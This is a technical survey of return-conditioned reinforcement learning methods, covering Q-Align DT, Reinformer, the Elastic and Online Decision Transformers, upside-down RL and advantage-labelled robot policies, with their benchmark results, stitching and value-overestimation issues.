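Pei and colleagues also tried moderate requests in EpiCare, which simulates patients receiving a series of treatments. They asked for 40% and 80% of the highest recorded return, so both requests were within the data. Compared with plain imitation, the lower request improved the clinical return by 22% and cut harmful events by 52%. The higher request improved the return by 65% and cut harmful events by 40%. A user could therefore give up some benefit for more safety with the same model, whereas the Decision Transformer and MTM barely responded to the change in request.

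### Putting actions in the right order

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* introduces Q-Align DT, which uses a value function during training instead of at test time. Its principle is that requesting a higher return should never lead to an action with a lower estimated value.

In each round of training, the network predicts an action for the recorded returns-to-go. The program then adds a random amount $\delta$ to all of them, and the network predicts again. If $\delta$ is positive, the new action should have at least as high an estimated value as the old one, and if $\delta$ is negative, at most as high. When the order is wrong, the network pays a penalty equal to the difference,

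$$\left|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s,\hat a)\right| ,$$

where $Q$ is the value function, $\hat a$ the original action and $\hat a^{\delta}$ the new one. When the order is right, there is no penalty. The ordinary imitation loss stays in place. The penalty concerns only the order, so it doesn't force the estimated value to equal the request. The link between a request for 50 and a return of 50 still has to come from the recordings.

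The random amounts are very large. For HalfCheetah, their typical size is 15,000 points, although an expert earns only about 12,000. Training therefore regularly includes high requests that no recording matches, as in Nguyen and colleagues' remedy for collapse. Nguyen and colleagues paired these requests with the best recorded actions, while Q-Align DT pairs them with actions of higher estimated value. Q-Align DT scored 43.3 on HalfCheetah medium when the random amounts had a typical size of 500 points, and between 64.7 and 66.7 when it was 1,000 or more.

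The value function also changes during training. The program estimates an action's value using what the model would do next if the request were higher than the recorded one. As the model improves, these estimates rise and lead it to choose still better actions. Freezing the value function after its initial training roughly tripled the error on the medium recordings, from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase was at low requests, where the robots often fell over early.

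One of the paper's theorems covers requests above every recorded return, where the imitation loss has no examples and only the penalty remains. The penalty is zero only if the chosen action's estimated value is at least as high as that of every recorded action in that situation. Given a high enough request, the ideal model therefore chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The theorem assumes a fixed value function, perfect training and recordings that cover every possible action. It does not establish that the value estimates are right.

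Another theorem explains why the ordering should help with ordinary requests. With five possible actions and ten possible requests in one situation, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) ways to assign an action to each request, but only 1,001 of them never assign a lower-value action to a higher request. With fewer candidate rules, the network needs less data to find a good one. This argument relies on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for trained networks, which still divides by return coverage, so it doesn't extend to returns that the behaviour policy never earns.

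### Where the plateau ends up

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* measures the error for requests far above the returns in the data, which Tanaka and colleagues do not. Each robot has one range of requests, regardless of which recordings are used. For HalfCheetah the range is −280 to 12,135, the returns that the benchmark scores as 0 and 100. On the medium recordings, where plain imitation scores about 42, more than half of these requests are probably above the dataset maximum.

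The errors alone are therefore enough to work out roughly what the curves look like. Suppose a model earns exactly the score requested, up to a best score of 65.3, and earns 65.3 for every higher request. Its root mean square error over requests from 0 to 100 would be 11.8. If it earned 65.3 whatever the request, the error would be 32.7. The table compares such calculations with the measured errors for HalfCheetah.

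| Recordings and model | Best score | Measured error | Error if diagonal, then level | Error if level throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Medium, RADT | 42.8 | 25.2 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
| Medium, Q-Align DT | 65.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 32.7 |
| Medium-replay, Decision Transformer | 36.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Medium-replay, RADT | 41.3 | 50.2 | 26.0 | 30.1 |
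| Medium-replay, Q-Align DT | 57.1 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 29.7 |

On the medium recordings, the Decision Transformer's error fits a flat curve. RADT's error fits a curve that follows the requests and then levels off at the same height, so the new architecture made the model follow requests more closely without raising the plateau. Q-Align DT's error fits a curve that follows the requests up to a plateau more than 20 points higher. Its average score of 65.3 very probably also exceeds the best recorded episode, because one fixed policy of medium skill produced all these recordings.

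RADT's error on the medium-replay recordings is larger than it would be if the achieved return had levelled off near its best score. The return must have fallen far below 41 at many of the high requests, a collapse like the one RvS showed. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation would also predict this for a network that can't disregard the request. On the same recordings, Tanaka and colleagues had measured an error of only 1.8 on their own scale for requests within the range of the data. The two results come from separate training runs by different groups, so a difference in set-up may also play a part.

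Across nine datasets for the Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah robots, the average error was 9.0 for Q-Align DT, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. RADT still followed requests best on two of the three Hopper datasets. QT, which pushes every action towards a high estimated value whatever the request, had an average error of 34.2. A value function alone can raise the score at which a model levels off while making its scores respond less to requests below that level.

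Two further experiments separate effects on the plateau's height from effects on the curve's straightness. Q-Align DT has an extra filter that helps the request reach the rest of the network. Without it, the error on the medium recordings rose from 9.2 to 14.2, but the best score hardly changed (87.7 against 87.2). Without the ordering penalty, the best score on HalfCheetah medium was 42.8, about the same as the Decision Transformer's, and even a weak penalty raised it to 61.7. The higher plateau therefore depends on the value function, and a high request only draws on it.

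### Estimated values above the data

A value function can correctly estimate a return above the dataset maximum. In the two-room game, it could add the best recorded scores from each room to get 13. But it has no data on the lever that nobody pulled, so any estimate for that lever is a guess.

Errors in Doctor's value estimates do more harm when the request is very high. With a moderate request, Doctor picks an action whose estimate is near the requested number, and errors in either direction can lead to a bad choice. When the request is above all the estimates, Doctor picks the action with the highest one, which is often too high by mistake. Suppose 300 actions are all worth 50 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will then be about 79 on average. Chen and colleagues did without a value function because of this weakness.

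Both methods are designed to stay close to the recorded actions. Pei and colleagues train their estimates only on recorded actions, and say that the check depends on accurate values in the regions the data support. Q-Align DT stops widening the gap between two actions once they are in the right order. When *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested a version that kept widening it, the score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker medium, but only from 65.5 to 63.4 on HalfCheetah.

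The paper also added random noise to the value estimates during training, and the scores fell only slightly. This suggests that the method tolerates small, scattered errors. It is weaker evidence that the method tolerates a value function that consistently overrates an action, because random noise, unlike a consistent error, averages out over many rounds of training.

The 65.3 on HalfCheetah is a return the model achieved when the researchers ran it in the simulator, so the value function must have been good enough there to guide the robot beyond its recordings. A user who has only the recordings couldn't confirm this, because the estimated value would be high whether the robot went on to achieve it or fell over.

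## Benchmark tests of stitching and learned values

Doctor and Q-Align DT aim to achieve whatever return a user requests. Several other methods use the same fixed recordings but aim for the highest possible score, mainly through stitching.

A hypothetical dataset contains two walks through a maze, and both pass through the same crossroads. One starts in the west and earns 6 before the crossroads and 1 after it, for a return of 7. The other starts in the east and earns 2 before the crossroads and 8 after it, for a return of 10. A player who starts in the west and follows the eastern walk's route after the crossroads earns 14, which is 4 more than the highest return in the dataset.

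No request works well for a Decision Transformer that starts in the west. If the user asks for 7, the model earns 6 and reaches the crossroads with a request of 1, so it follows the western walk to the end. If the user asks for 14, the request at the crossroads would be 8, which is right, but no recording shows how to act in the west with a request for 14. In *Reinformer*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024) use a similar maze with a bomb near the start and point out that an unsupported request could send the model into it.

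The remedy, as in expert-return inference, is to choose a new request at each point, 7 in the west and 8 at the crossroads.

### Estimating the highest return the data support

In a large dataset with continuous states, few recordings pass through exactly the same state, so a network has to estimate the highest return from similar states instead of looking it up. A network trained on ordinary squared error would learn the average return. Expectile regression, which Doctor also uses for its value estimates, pushes the estimate towards the highest return. It multiplies the squared error by a setting $m$ if the estimate is too low and by $1-m$ if it is too high, so at $m = 0.99$ underestimates count 99 times as much as overestimates of the same size.

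Suppose the recorded returns from one state are 10, 16 and 35. With $m = 0.5$, the estimate is their average, 20.3. With $m = 0.9$, it is 31. At that value, the weighted distance to the highest return, 0.9 × 4, equals the total weighted distance to the other two, 0.1 × (21 + 15). With $m = 0.99$, the estimate is 34.6. Zhuang and colleagues prove that the ideal estimate approaches the highest recorded return as $m$ approaches 1, and never exceeds it.

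A rare return has much less influence. If one recording in 1,000 returned 35 and all the others returned 10, the estimate at $m = 0.99$ would be only about 12. This partly protects against lucky episodes, but it can also hide a rare good one.

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that an estimate such as 31 matches none of the recorded returns. They suggest quantile regression, which uses the size of each error instead of its square. In the example with three returns, it gives exactly 35 for any quantile level above two thirds.

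Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of regression in a small maze where the model could reach the goal only by stitching. When 10% of the recordings reached the goal, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, the model needed 0.99, and 0.90 failed. The right setting therefore depends on how rare the good returns are.

### Reinformer and the Elastic Decision Transformer

Reinformer is a transformer that first estimates the highest return from the current situation and then predicts the action that goes with that return. After each move, it makes a new estimate instead of subtracting the reward from the old one. In the crossroads maze, this should produce the two requests that lead to a total of 14.

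However, Reinformer's estimate also depends on the previous steps. If the network's input at the crossroads includes the western start, the best recorded return with that history is 1, because the only player who came from the west then earned 1. The network therefore stitches only if it generalizes across histories.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses this by varying how much history the network receives. At each step, the program estimates the highest return for several history lengths and keeps the length with the highest estimate. For a player who reaches the crossroads from the west, the full history gives an estimate of 1 and the crossroads alone gives 8, so the program drops the earlier steps. For a player from the east, both give 8, so the program can keep the longer history, which tends to make predictions steadier. It then chooses the request with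 the same kind of exponential tilt as expert-return inference.

Wu and colleagues compared this rule with fixed histories. On Hopper medium-replay, the model scored 62.6 with 5 steps of history, 67.6 with 20 steps and 89.0 with a variable history. On Walker medium-replay, the scores were 44.3, 64.5 and 74.8. On the Hopper medium recordings, the variable history was no better than 20 steps. Across six datasets, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, against 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for IQL.

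### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues analyzed an ideal model whose requested return is always the highest recorded from its current state. They proved that it earns at least as much on average as an ideal model whose requested return follows the subtraction rule. In a deterministic environment, this is because the model can always continue along the recorded episode it is following, and it switches only to one with a higher return-to-go. It therefore earns at least as much as the best recorded episode from the same starting state.

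They bound a trained network's loss relative to this ideal. The part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound has return coverage in its denominator, as does Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for trained networks.

Even with the guarantee, the stitching may not be the best possible. Liu and colleagues give a three-step example in which the state never changes, so a player can switch between recordings at any step.

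| Episode | Step 1 reward | Step 2 reward | Step 3 reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 65 | 15 | 1 | 81 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |

The highest returns-to-go are 81 at the start, 35 at the second step and 15 at the third. A model conditioned on these values selects B's first action and then C's last two, for a total of 100. This beats the dataset maximum of 81, but A's first action followed by C's last two would earn 105. The model doesn't select A's first action because A's poor later actions lowered its return to 80.

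To fix this, Liu and colleagues relabel the recordings from the last step backwards. The new return-to-go for an action is its reward plus the highest return available at the next step, or the total from following the same recording if that is higher. A's first action is now labeled 70 + 35 = 105, B's is labeled 100 and C's is labeled 75. If the program requests 105, the model chooses A's first action.

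A return of 105 is above the dataset maximum, but the network has now trained on an example with that label, so it doesn't have to extrapolate when asked for 105.

In a deterministic game with $H$ steps, $H-1$ rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. After those rounds, the labels equal the action values that a value-based method would calculate. The guarantee of full stitching therefore comes from computing a value function, even though the network still learns by imitation. The benchmark tests use the version without relabelling.

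The guarantee fails when luck affects the return. In the two-button game, the target return would always be 1, so the model would always gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their target policy can be arbitrarily poor in random environments, and leave this as an open problem.

### Using a value function in training or at test time

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a value function to separate skill from luck. In one of its examples, a gamble has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns 0, so it averages 1, while a safe action always returns 10.

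The critic is a value function that learns from the recordings to predict the average and spread of the returns that follow an action. The transformer then trains with two losses. The first penalizes departures from the recorded action. The second penalizes the gap between the requested return and the critic's average for the transformer's action, with a larger penalty for a shortfall than for an excess. With a request for 100, the gamble's average falls short by 99 and the safe action's by 90, so the second loss is lower for the safe action. The critic guides only the training, and the user still supplies a request at test time.

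*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses value estimates at both stages. During training, it gives more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage, which is the difference between the action's estimated value and that of the state. The weight grows exponentially with the advantage, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies an action's influence by about 4.5. Another term in the loss rewards the transformer for choosing actions with high estimated values.

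At test time, the program gives the transformer several requests and gets a candidate action for each. The transformer predicts the next few steps for each candidate, and the program takes the action whose predicted path has the highest total value, whether or not that path matches a request. The user therefore doesn't have to find the right request.

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the requested return with a requested advantage. It labels every recorded action with its estimated advantage. At test time, a separate network estimates the highest advantage available in the current state. This allows stitching because an action's label no longer depends only on how its own episode ended.

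Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, leave the trained transformer as it is and adjust its chosen action at test time:

$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a_i) .$$

Here $Q$ is the value function and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ gives the direction in which the estimated value rises fastest. The program repeats the adjustment several times and uses the action with the highest estimate, which may be one no recorded player took.

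Stitching alone can't do this, because it only recombines recorded actions. Lin and colleagues show the difference with a one-step task in which an action $a$ earns $1-a^2$. The recordings contain only actions above 0.5 or below −0.5, so every recorded reward is less than 0.75. If the transformer outputs 0.6, one adjustment with $\eta = 0.1$ and an exact value function changes it to 0.48, which earns 0.77.

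In the test, the action gradient found actions inside the gap, while the Decision Transformer and a version with predicted returns gained little or nothing from them. The task is easy for a value function, though. The reward curve is smooth and the recordings cover both sides of the gap, so the network only has to fill in the middle.

### Results in mazes

AntMaze tests stitching more directly than the running-robot tasks do, because few recordings cover the whole route from start to goal. Liu and colleagues report the success rates below, in percent. The hybrid combines their request rule with QT's value function and training method.

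| Method | U-shaped maze | U-shaped maze, diverse recordings | Medium maze, diverse recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 59.2 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision Transformer with estimated highest returns | 72.8 | 63.2 | 2.4 |
| Hybrid with a value function | 97.8 | 84.6 | 50.2 |
| QT | 96.7 | 96.7 | 59.3 |

Changing the requests helped in the U-shaped maze but hardly at all in the medium maze, where the large gain came with the value function. QT did even better in the medium maze without the new request rule. But QT also picks requests by their estimated value, so its result doesn't show that the choice of request is irrelevant.

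Zheng and colleagues report 100.0, 100.0 and 30.0 for their method in the same three settings, against 59.2, 66.2 and 7.5 for the Decision Transformer. In the medium maze, IQL, an ordinary value-based method, reached 70.0, well ahead of the value-guided transformer. The figures need some caution because a different table in the paper gives 20.0 instead of 30.0, and one score after further training is 110.0, which can't be a success rate.

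Maze2D is an easier navigation task in which a point moves through a maze. Lin and colleagues list these scores:

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 18.1 | 31.7 | 35.7 |
| Reinformer | 57.2 | 85.6 | 47.4 |
| Reinformer with action gradient | 71.5 | 90.2 | 32.2 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | −8.9 | 86.1 | 23.8 |

Here, estimating the highest return was enough to improve scores greatly without a value function. The action gradient raised two scores and lowered the third. Some of these changes may have another cause, because Lin and colleagues also gave their version of Reinformer a variable history, and the plain Reinformer scores come from the original paper.

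### Results on the simulated robots

In Lin and colleagues' comparison across nine robot datasets, the Decision Transformer averages 73.8, Reinformer 78.8, the critic-guided method 82.4, and Reinformer with the action gradient 84.2. Zheng and colleagues report 84.1 for their own method. About two fifths of the critic-guided method's total gain over the Decision Transformer comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where it scored 96.9 against 65.1.

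Some apparent gains from better requests have little to do with stitching. Liu and colleagues tested RvS with fixed requests at 70%, 90% and 110% of the range from random to expert play, and with their own rule, which requests the estimated highest return. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, RvS scored 15.2, 9.6 and 5.2 with the fixed requests and about 38 with the rule. But Emmons and colleagues had already reached 38.0 on that dataset by tuning the request to 40. The new rule didn't raise the best score, though it usefully found a suitable request without trials in the environment.

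The Decision Transformer is less sensitive to excessive requests and gained less from the new rule. Its average over the nine datasets rose from 74.7 to 76.5.

### The missing comparison with the best recording

These benchmark tables all compare algorithms with one another, and none lists the score of the best recorded episode. A model can therefore beat the Decision Transformer by 30 points and still score below that episode. Wu and colleagues come closest to a comparison with the data. Their model scores 89.0 when trained on Hopper's medium-replay recordings and 63.5 when trained on the medium recordings. This suggests that it made good use of varied recordings, but a single recorded episode could still have scored above 89.

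AntMaze can't test whether a model can exceed the highest return in its training data. Reaching the goal earns the highest possible return, so a dataset with even one success contains the maximum. A higher success rate shows that the model reaches the goal more reliably or from harder starting points.

HalfCheetah medium is more informative. A single policy produced all its recordings, and plain imitation scores about 42. The Elastic Decision Transformer scored 42.5, Reinformer 42.9 and the Decision Transformer with Liu and colleagues' request rule 43.2. The action gradient reached 46.1, while Liu and colleagues' hybrid and QT both reached about 51. On average, the last two may well have beaten the best recording. Both use a value function, but that wasn't sufficient by itself, since the critic-guided and value-guided methods scored only 43.0 and 43.9.

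### Overestimation comes back

Every method here that improves on the Decision Transformer adds maximization over either recorded returns or estimated values. Maximizing over estimated values brings back the overestimation that the Decision Transformer was meant to avoid.

Wang and colleagues warn that their critic may overestimate the value of actions unlike those in the data. To limit this, they keep the imitation loss and stop training the critic when its errors on held-out recordings indicate overfitting. They also start the critic's influence on the transformer at zero and increase it gradually.

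Errors can also build up as the value function is trained. Its estimate for one step usually depends on its estimate for the next, so if the program picks the next action because its value is overestimated, the earlier estimate rises too. Lin and colleagues therefore train the value function only on recorded actions and apply the gradient afterwards. Gao and colleagues also learn values only from recorded actions and freeze them before training the transformer. Zheng and colleagues train two value networks and use the lower estimate.

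These precautions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. The action gradient still relies on the critic's estimates for actions outside the recordings, and Lin and colleagues found that larger adjustments lowered scores in most of their tests. They suggest that the estimated best action may differ from the true one.

Using values during training can also lower scores. When Lin and colleagues weighted Reinformer's imitation loss by estimated values, its score on Hopper medium-expert fell from 107.8 to 30.1. They used the same settings for every environment, so tuning might have prevented some of the drop.

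Zheng and colleagues tested the components of their method separately, and the results show how much the restraint from training matters. In the U-shaped AntMaze, choosing among candidate actions by estimated value scored 0.0 without the two value terms in training. Training with both terms scored 95.9 without this selection step and 100.0 with it, so selection helped only when the transformer had already learned to propose good actions.

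## Trials in which the model gathers new data

A model that can act in its environment gets feedback when asked for a return above the dataset maximum, which offline training can't provide. A program records the return from each attempt, and the model trains on the result. The training data may then include returns it previously lacked.

In the ball example, the recorded speeds stop at 3 and the user asks for 4. New trials can raise that limit in two ways. If the network extends the pattern, it hits harder and the program records a speed of 4, which puts 4 within the range of the data. If the network keeps hitting at about 3, it can still make progress as long as its hits vary a little at random. Some come out at 3.2 and the program labels them 3.2, so after retraining the network can produce that speed when asked, and the next round starts from 3.2.

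Both networks end up with higher scores than the original data contain, but in the second case a request for 3 would have had the same effect as the request for 4. An agent's improvement over many rounds may therefore come from high requests, random variation, or the rewards measured on new attempts, and few experiments separate these causes.

### The loop in upside-down reinforcement learning

Srivastava and colleagues start with 30 to 50 episodes of random actions. Each round, they train the network on the stored episodes, let it play 20 new ones and add these to the store, which keeps only the best few hundred episodes (or the best 50 in one task). They label each new episode with the score the network earned, so if they request 240 and it earns 190, the episode becomes an example of how to earn 190.

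For each new episode, the program looks at a group of the highest-scoring stored episodes and draws a request at random from the range

$$[\,M,\ M+S\,],$$

where $M$ is the average return of the group and $S$ is its standard deviation. In tests, the request is $M$.

These requests are less ambitious than they seem. In the moon-landing game, the group contains 100 episodes. If their returns were spread evenly from 200 to 260, the requests would fall between 230 and 247, below the record of 260. A request exceeds the record only when most of the group's returns are close to the highest and a few are well below it.

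Swimmer, in which a three-link robot moves through a thick liquid, is the extreme case. The search for good settings chose a group of one episode. The standard deviation of a single return is zero, so every request should equal the best return so far, and the agent could only have set new records through random variation in its actions and the network's generalization. It still improved steadily and beat two established algorithms, TRPO and PPO.

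By repeating this loop, the agent reached returns far above those in its starting data. It learned to land the spacecraft with average returns above 200, in a task where a crash loses 100 points and random control seldom avoids one. In a game of dodging fireballs, it comfortably beat two conventional algorithms. It learned to balance a double pendulum more slowly than the algorithms it was compared with, and some of its 20 training runs failed to solve that task in the time allowed.

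Srivastava and colleagues credit this success partly to the tasks, which had few action dimensions and enough randomness to produce new behaviour. They warn that a poor choice of exploratory requests can slow or stop learning. Keeping only the best episodes is also a problem in games of chance, because the store will collect lucky ones. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) uses a later version of the algorithm that replaces the network's choice with a random action at a fixed rate.

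After training, the agents could often still achieve lower returns when asked for them. For one moon-landing agent, the correlation between requested and achieved return was about 0.98, even though most of its later training episodes had scored near the maximum. When all rewards were delayed to the end of the episode, another agent scored above 200 for most requests, while an agent that differed only in its random seed achieved returns close to those requested.

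### The Online Decision Transformer

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) first train the model offline on recordings, instead of starting from random play, and then let it gather about 200,000 steps of new experience. (A different Zheng worked on the Value-Guided Decision Transformer.)

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for a given input, so it would never try anything different in the same situation. The online version outputs a bell curve for each joint, with a mean and a spread, and samples from it while exploring. Training solves

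$$\min_\theta\ J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H_\theta \ge \beta .$$

$J$ is low when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. $H$ is the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, averaged over 20 consecutive steps. The constraint keeps this average from falling below $\beta$.

Zheng and colleagues set the entropy limit $\beta$ to −1 for each joint (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative). For a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a scale where forces run from −1 to 1. The limit applies to the average entropy, so the model can act precisely when it needs to and vary its actions more at other times. *OnDeFog* (2026), which adapts the method to missing observations, describes this as exploring at steps where a different action does little harm. In one Hopper run the entropy stayed above the limit without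 the constraint having to raise it, whereas in Walker runs it settled at the limit.

The store, or replay buffer, starts with the highest-return recordings, up to 1,000 of them for the robots. After each new episode, the program adds it to the store, removes the oldest one and trains the network for 300 updates. A new episode stays for a while even if its return was low, unlike in upside-down reinforcement learning.

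The return requested during exploration is twice the return requested in testing. For Hopper, the requests are 7,200 during exploration and 3,600 in testing. For AntMaze, the exploration request is 2, although the maximum return is 1, earned by reaching the goal. Zheng and colleagues describe the exploration request as twice an expert's return, but the HalfCheetah request of 12,000 is only about equal to the return of the benchmark's expert.

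### What doubling the request adds

The paper's appendix reports the same experiment with the exploration request set equal to the test request. Those results fall between the offline scores and the main results.

| Recordings | Offline model | After new data, ordinary request | After new data, doubled request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 67.0 | 95.7 | 97.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.6 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
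| Walker, medium | 72.2 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.9 | 71.8 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 40.0 | 40.9 | 40.4 |
| Ant, medium | 91.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 86.6 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| AntMaze, U-shaped | 53.1 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| AntMaze, U-shaped, diverse | 50.2 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

Over the eight running-robot datasets, the average rises from 69.4 to 73.8 with the ordinary request and to 75.6 with the doubled one. Taken at face value, doubling the request accounts for a little under a third of the gain. Much of that comes from one Walker dataset, and Zheng and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable. In AntMaze, the impossible request makes almost no difference. (The main results give 56.0 instead of 58.2 for the last entry.)

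Even the ordinary request is high for most of these recordings, so the comparison doesn't show that a modest request would be enough. Zheng and colleagues also tried requests taken from the returns in the replay buffer. On Hopper, a fixed request of 7,200 did better than any of these, and requests from higher percentiles of the buffer's returns did better than those from lower ones. These results favor high requests, but the runs with low requests also gathered less data, because a Hopper that scores poorly falls over early, which ends the episode. Requests far above twice the expert's return lowered the score slightly and made it less consistent.

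Some of the remaining gain also comes from settings rather than new experience, because Zheng and colleagues configured the offline and online models differently. For Hopper medium, which accounts for about three fifths of the total improvement on the running robots, they shortened the history at test time from 20 steps to 5 and removed the network's record of each step's position in the episode. They also stopped the initial offline training after 5,000 to 10,000 updates instead of 100,000, because longer training seemed to hurt exploration.

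The benefit of randomness in the model's actions is clearest over longer training. On Hopper, a version without it began to decline after about 600,000 new steps, and a larger network without it deteriorated sooner and fluctuated. The versions that sampled their actions remained stable. This ablation suggests that randomness protects against such declines, but it is weaker evidence about the gains in the first 200,000 steps.

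Continued improvement seems to require labelling each new episode with the return it achieved. When Zheng and colleagues kept the requested return as the label for new Hopper episodes, progress soon stopped at a mediocre level. This is expected, because an episode that earned 2,000 but is labelled 7,200 trains the network to produce mediocre play when 7,200 is requested.

On HalfCheetah, the loop barely changed the score even with all these ingredients. SAC, a conventional algorithm that learns a value function, reached 55.7 from scratch with the same 200,000 steps, so that much experience was enough to learn a better way of running. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the loop collected only about 200 new episodes, compared with 1,000 in the medium recordings. Having so little new data may have slowed the loop, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Hopper improved greatly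 with the same number of new steps.

As with the offline benchmarks, the paper doesn't list the best recorded return, so these scores don't prove that the average online return exceeded it.

The new data also changed how the model responds to requests. Before online training on Hopper, the achieved return rose with the requested return and levelled off at about 0.85 on the paper's scale, where 1 is presumably an expert's return. Afterwards, the achieved return was nearly the same for all requests above about 0.1, with a slight decline at extreme requests. This is probably because all the new episodes come from the same high request. Their returns differ partly because of random variation, so relabelling attaches many different returns to much the same behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model may be settling on a single policy.

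It is less clear whether a Decision Transformer can learn this way without starting from recorded data. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no work that trained one purely online, and suggested that constantly changing data would probably be too damaging. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) trained the online version from scratch on a set of small control problems. The model did worse than simple methods that learn to predict the next state, and asking it for too high a return was sometimes catastrophic. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) keeps the initial offline training and adds training signals from conventional reinforcement learning.

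### Robots that act on "Advantage: positive"

A designer can avoid choosing a target return by asking for a better result than usual. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) took a step in this direction with commands that specify a relation to a number, such as a return greater than 50. In two simple tasks, agents learned from their own trials to follow such commands.

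Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a yes-or-no version of return conditioning on real robots. Its model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) labels each recorded action by its advantage, the amount by which it beats the robot's usual result from that situation.

A separate value function estimates the number of steps left until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose a robot is partway through folding a shirt and usually needs another 60 seconds. If it moves for 2 seconds and then needs only another 50, the movement has saved 8 seconds, which is its advantage. When the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example, and otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". When the robot performs the task, it is always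 given the text "Advantage: positive".

In each round, the robots attempt the task, people mark the attempts as successes or failures, and the value function and the robot model train again on all the data gathered so far. Operators can also take over to correct a mistake, and Amin and colleagues always label these corrections positive.

A model conditioned on one of two labels cannot be asked for an unprecedented score, because both labels are common in its training data. But the standard for a positive label can rise. Although the request is the same in every round, fewer of the old actions may count as positive after the value function is retrained. For example, if the usual remaining time drops from 60 seconds to 45, a movement that once counted as saving 8 seconds now counts as losing 7.

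Adding data from the robots' own attempts and human corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate by about half. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues left out the corrections and collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successful folds per hour rose by 50%. That gain must come from variation in the robots' own behaviour and the new success labels. In a stricter folding test, also without corrections, the robots reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts. Box assembly, which included corrections, got slower after the first round but finished at twice its original rate.

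Amin and colleagues also trained on the T-shirt data with two other methods. One gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, and the other is a version of PPO, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher advantage. Both struggled to improve on the model from before the robot trials. All three methods had the same new reward information, so how they used it mattered a great deal. The comparison is weaker for the weighting method because it started from a model that had not trained with advantage labels.

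Amin and colleagues describe their robots' exploration as largely greedy. The robots relied on random variation in the model's movements and on human corrections to find anything new, which is reasonable when the starting model already does most of the task. Amin and colleagues did not compare the final model's speed with the fastest human demonstration's, so the results show improvement over the earlier models but not whether the final model was faster than that demonstration.

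### Exaggerating the difference

A yes-or-no label can still express a stronger demand through guidance, a technique from image generators. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply it to models that begin with a random action and refine it in small steps. They train one network on actions with the label and, a tenth of the time, without it. At each refinement step, the program combines the network's two predictions:

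$$v = v_{\text{plain}} + w\,(v_{\text{positive}} - v_{\text{plain}}).$$

A weight $w$ of 0 gives plain imitation, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning on the label. Higher weights exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. If the plain prediction points towards a force of 4 and the prediction conditioned on the positive label points towards 5, a weight of 3 points towards 7, which may be more force than any recording contains.

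In theory, guidance samples actions from

$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \beta(a\mid s)\;P(\text{positive}\mid s,a)^w ,$$

where $\beta$ is again the behaviour policy. Suppose the recorded players go left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the probability of a positive label is 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right. The model goes right 33% of the time at a weight of 1, 67% at 3 and almost always at 10. As with conditioning on returns, no weight can make the ideal model take an action that the behaviour policy never takes, so a guided robot that uses an unrecorded force of 7 is extrapolating.

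Frans and colleagues prove that the ideal guided policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy if better actions always receive at least as much weight as worse ones. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and it doesn't imply that a guidance weight of 3 will beat a guidance weight of 1.

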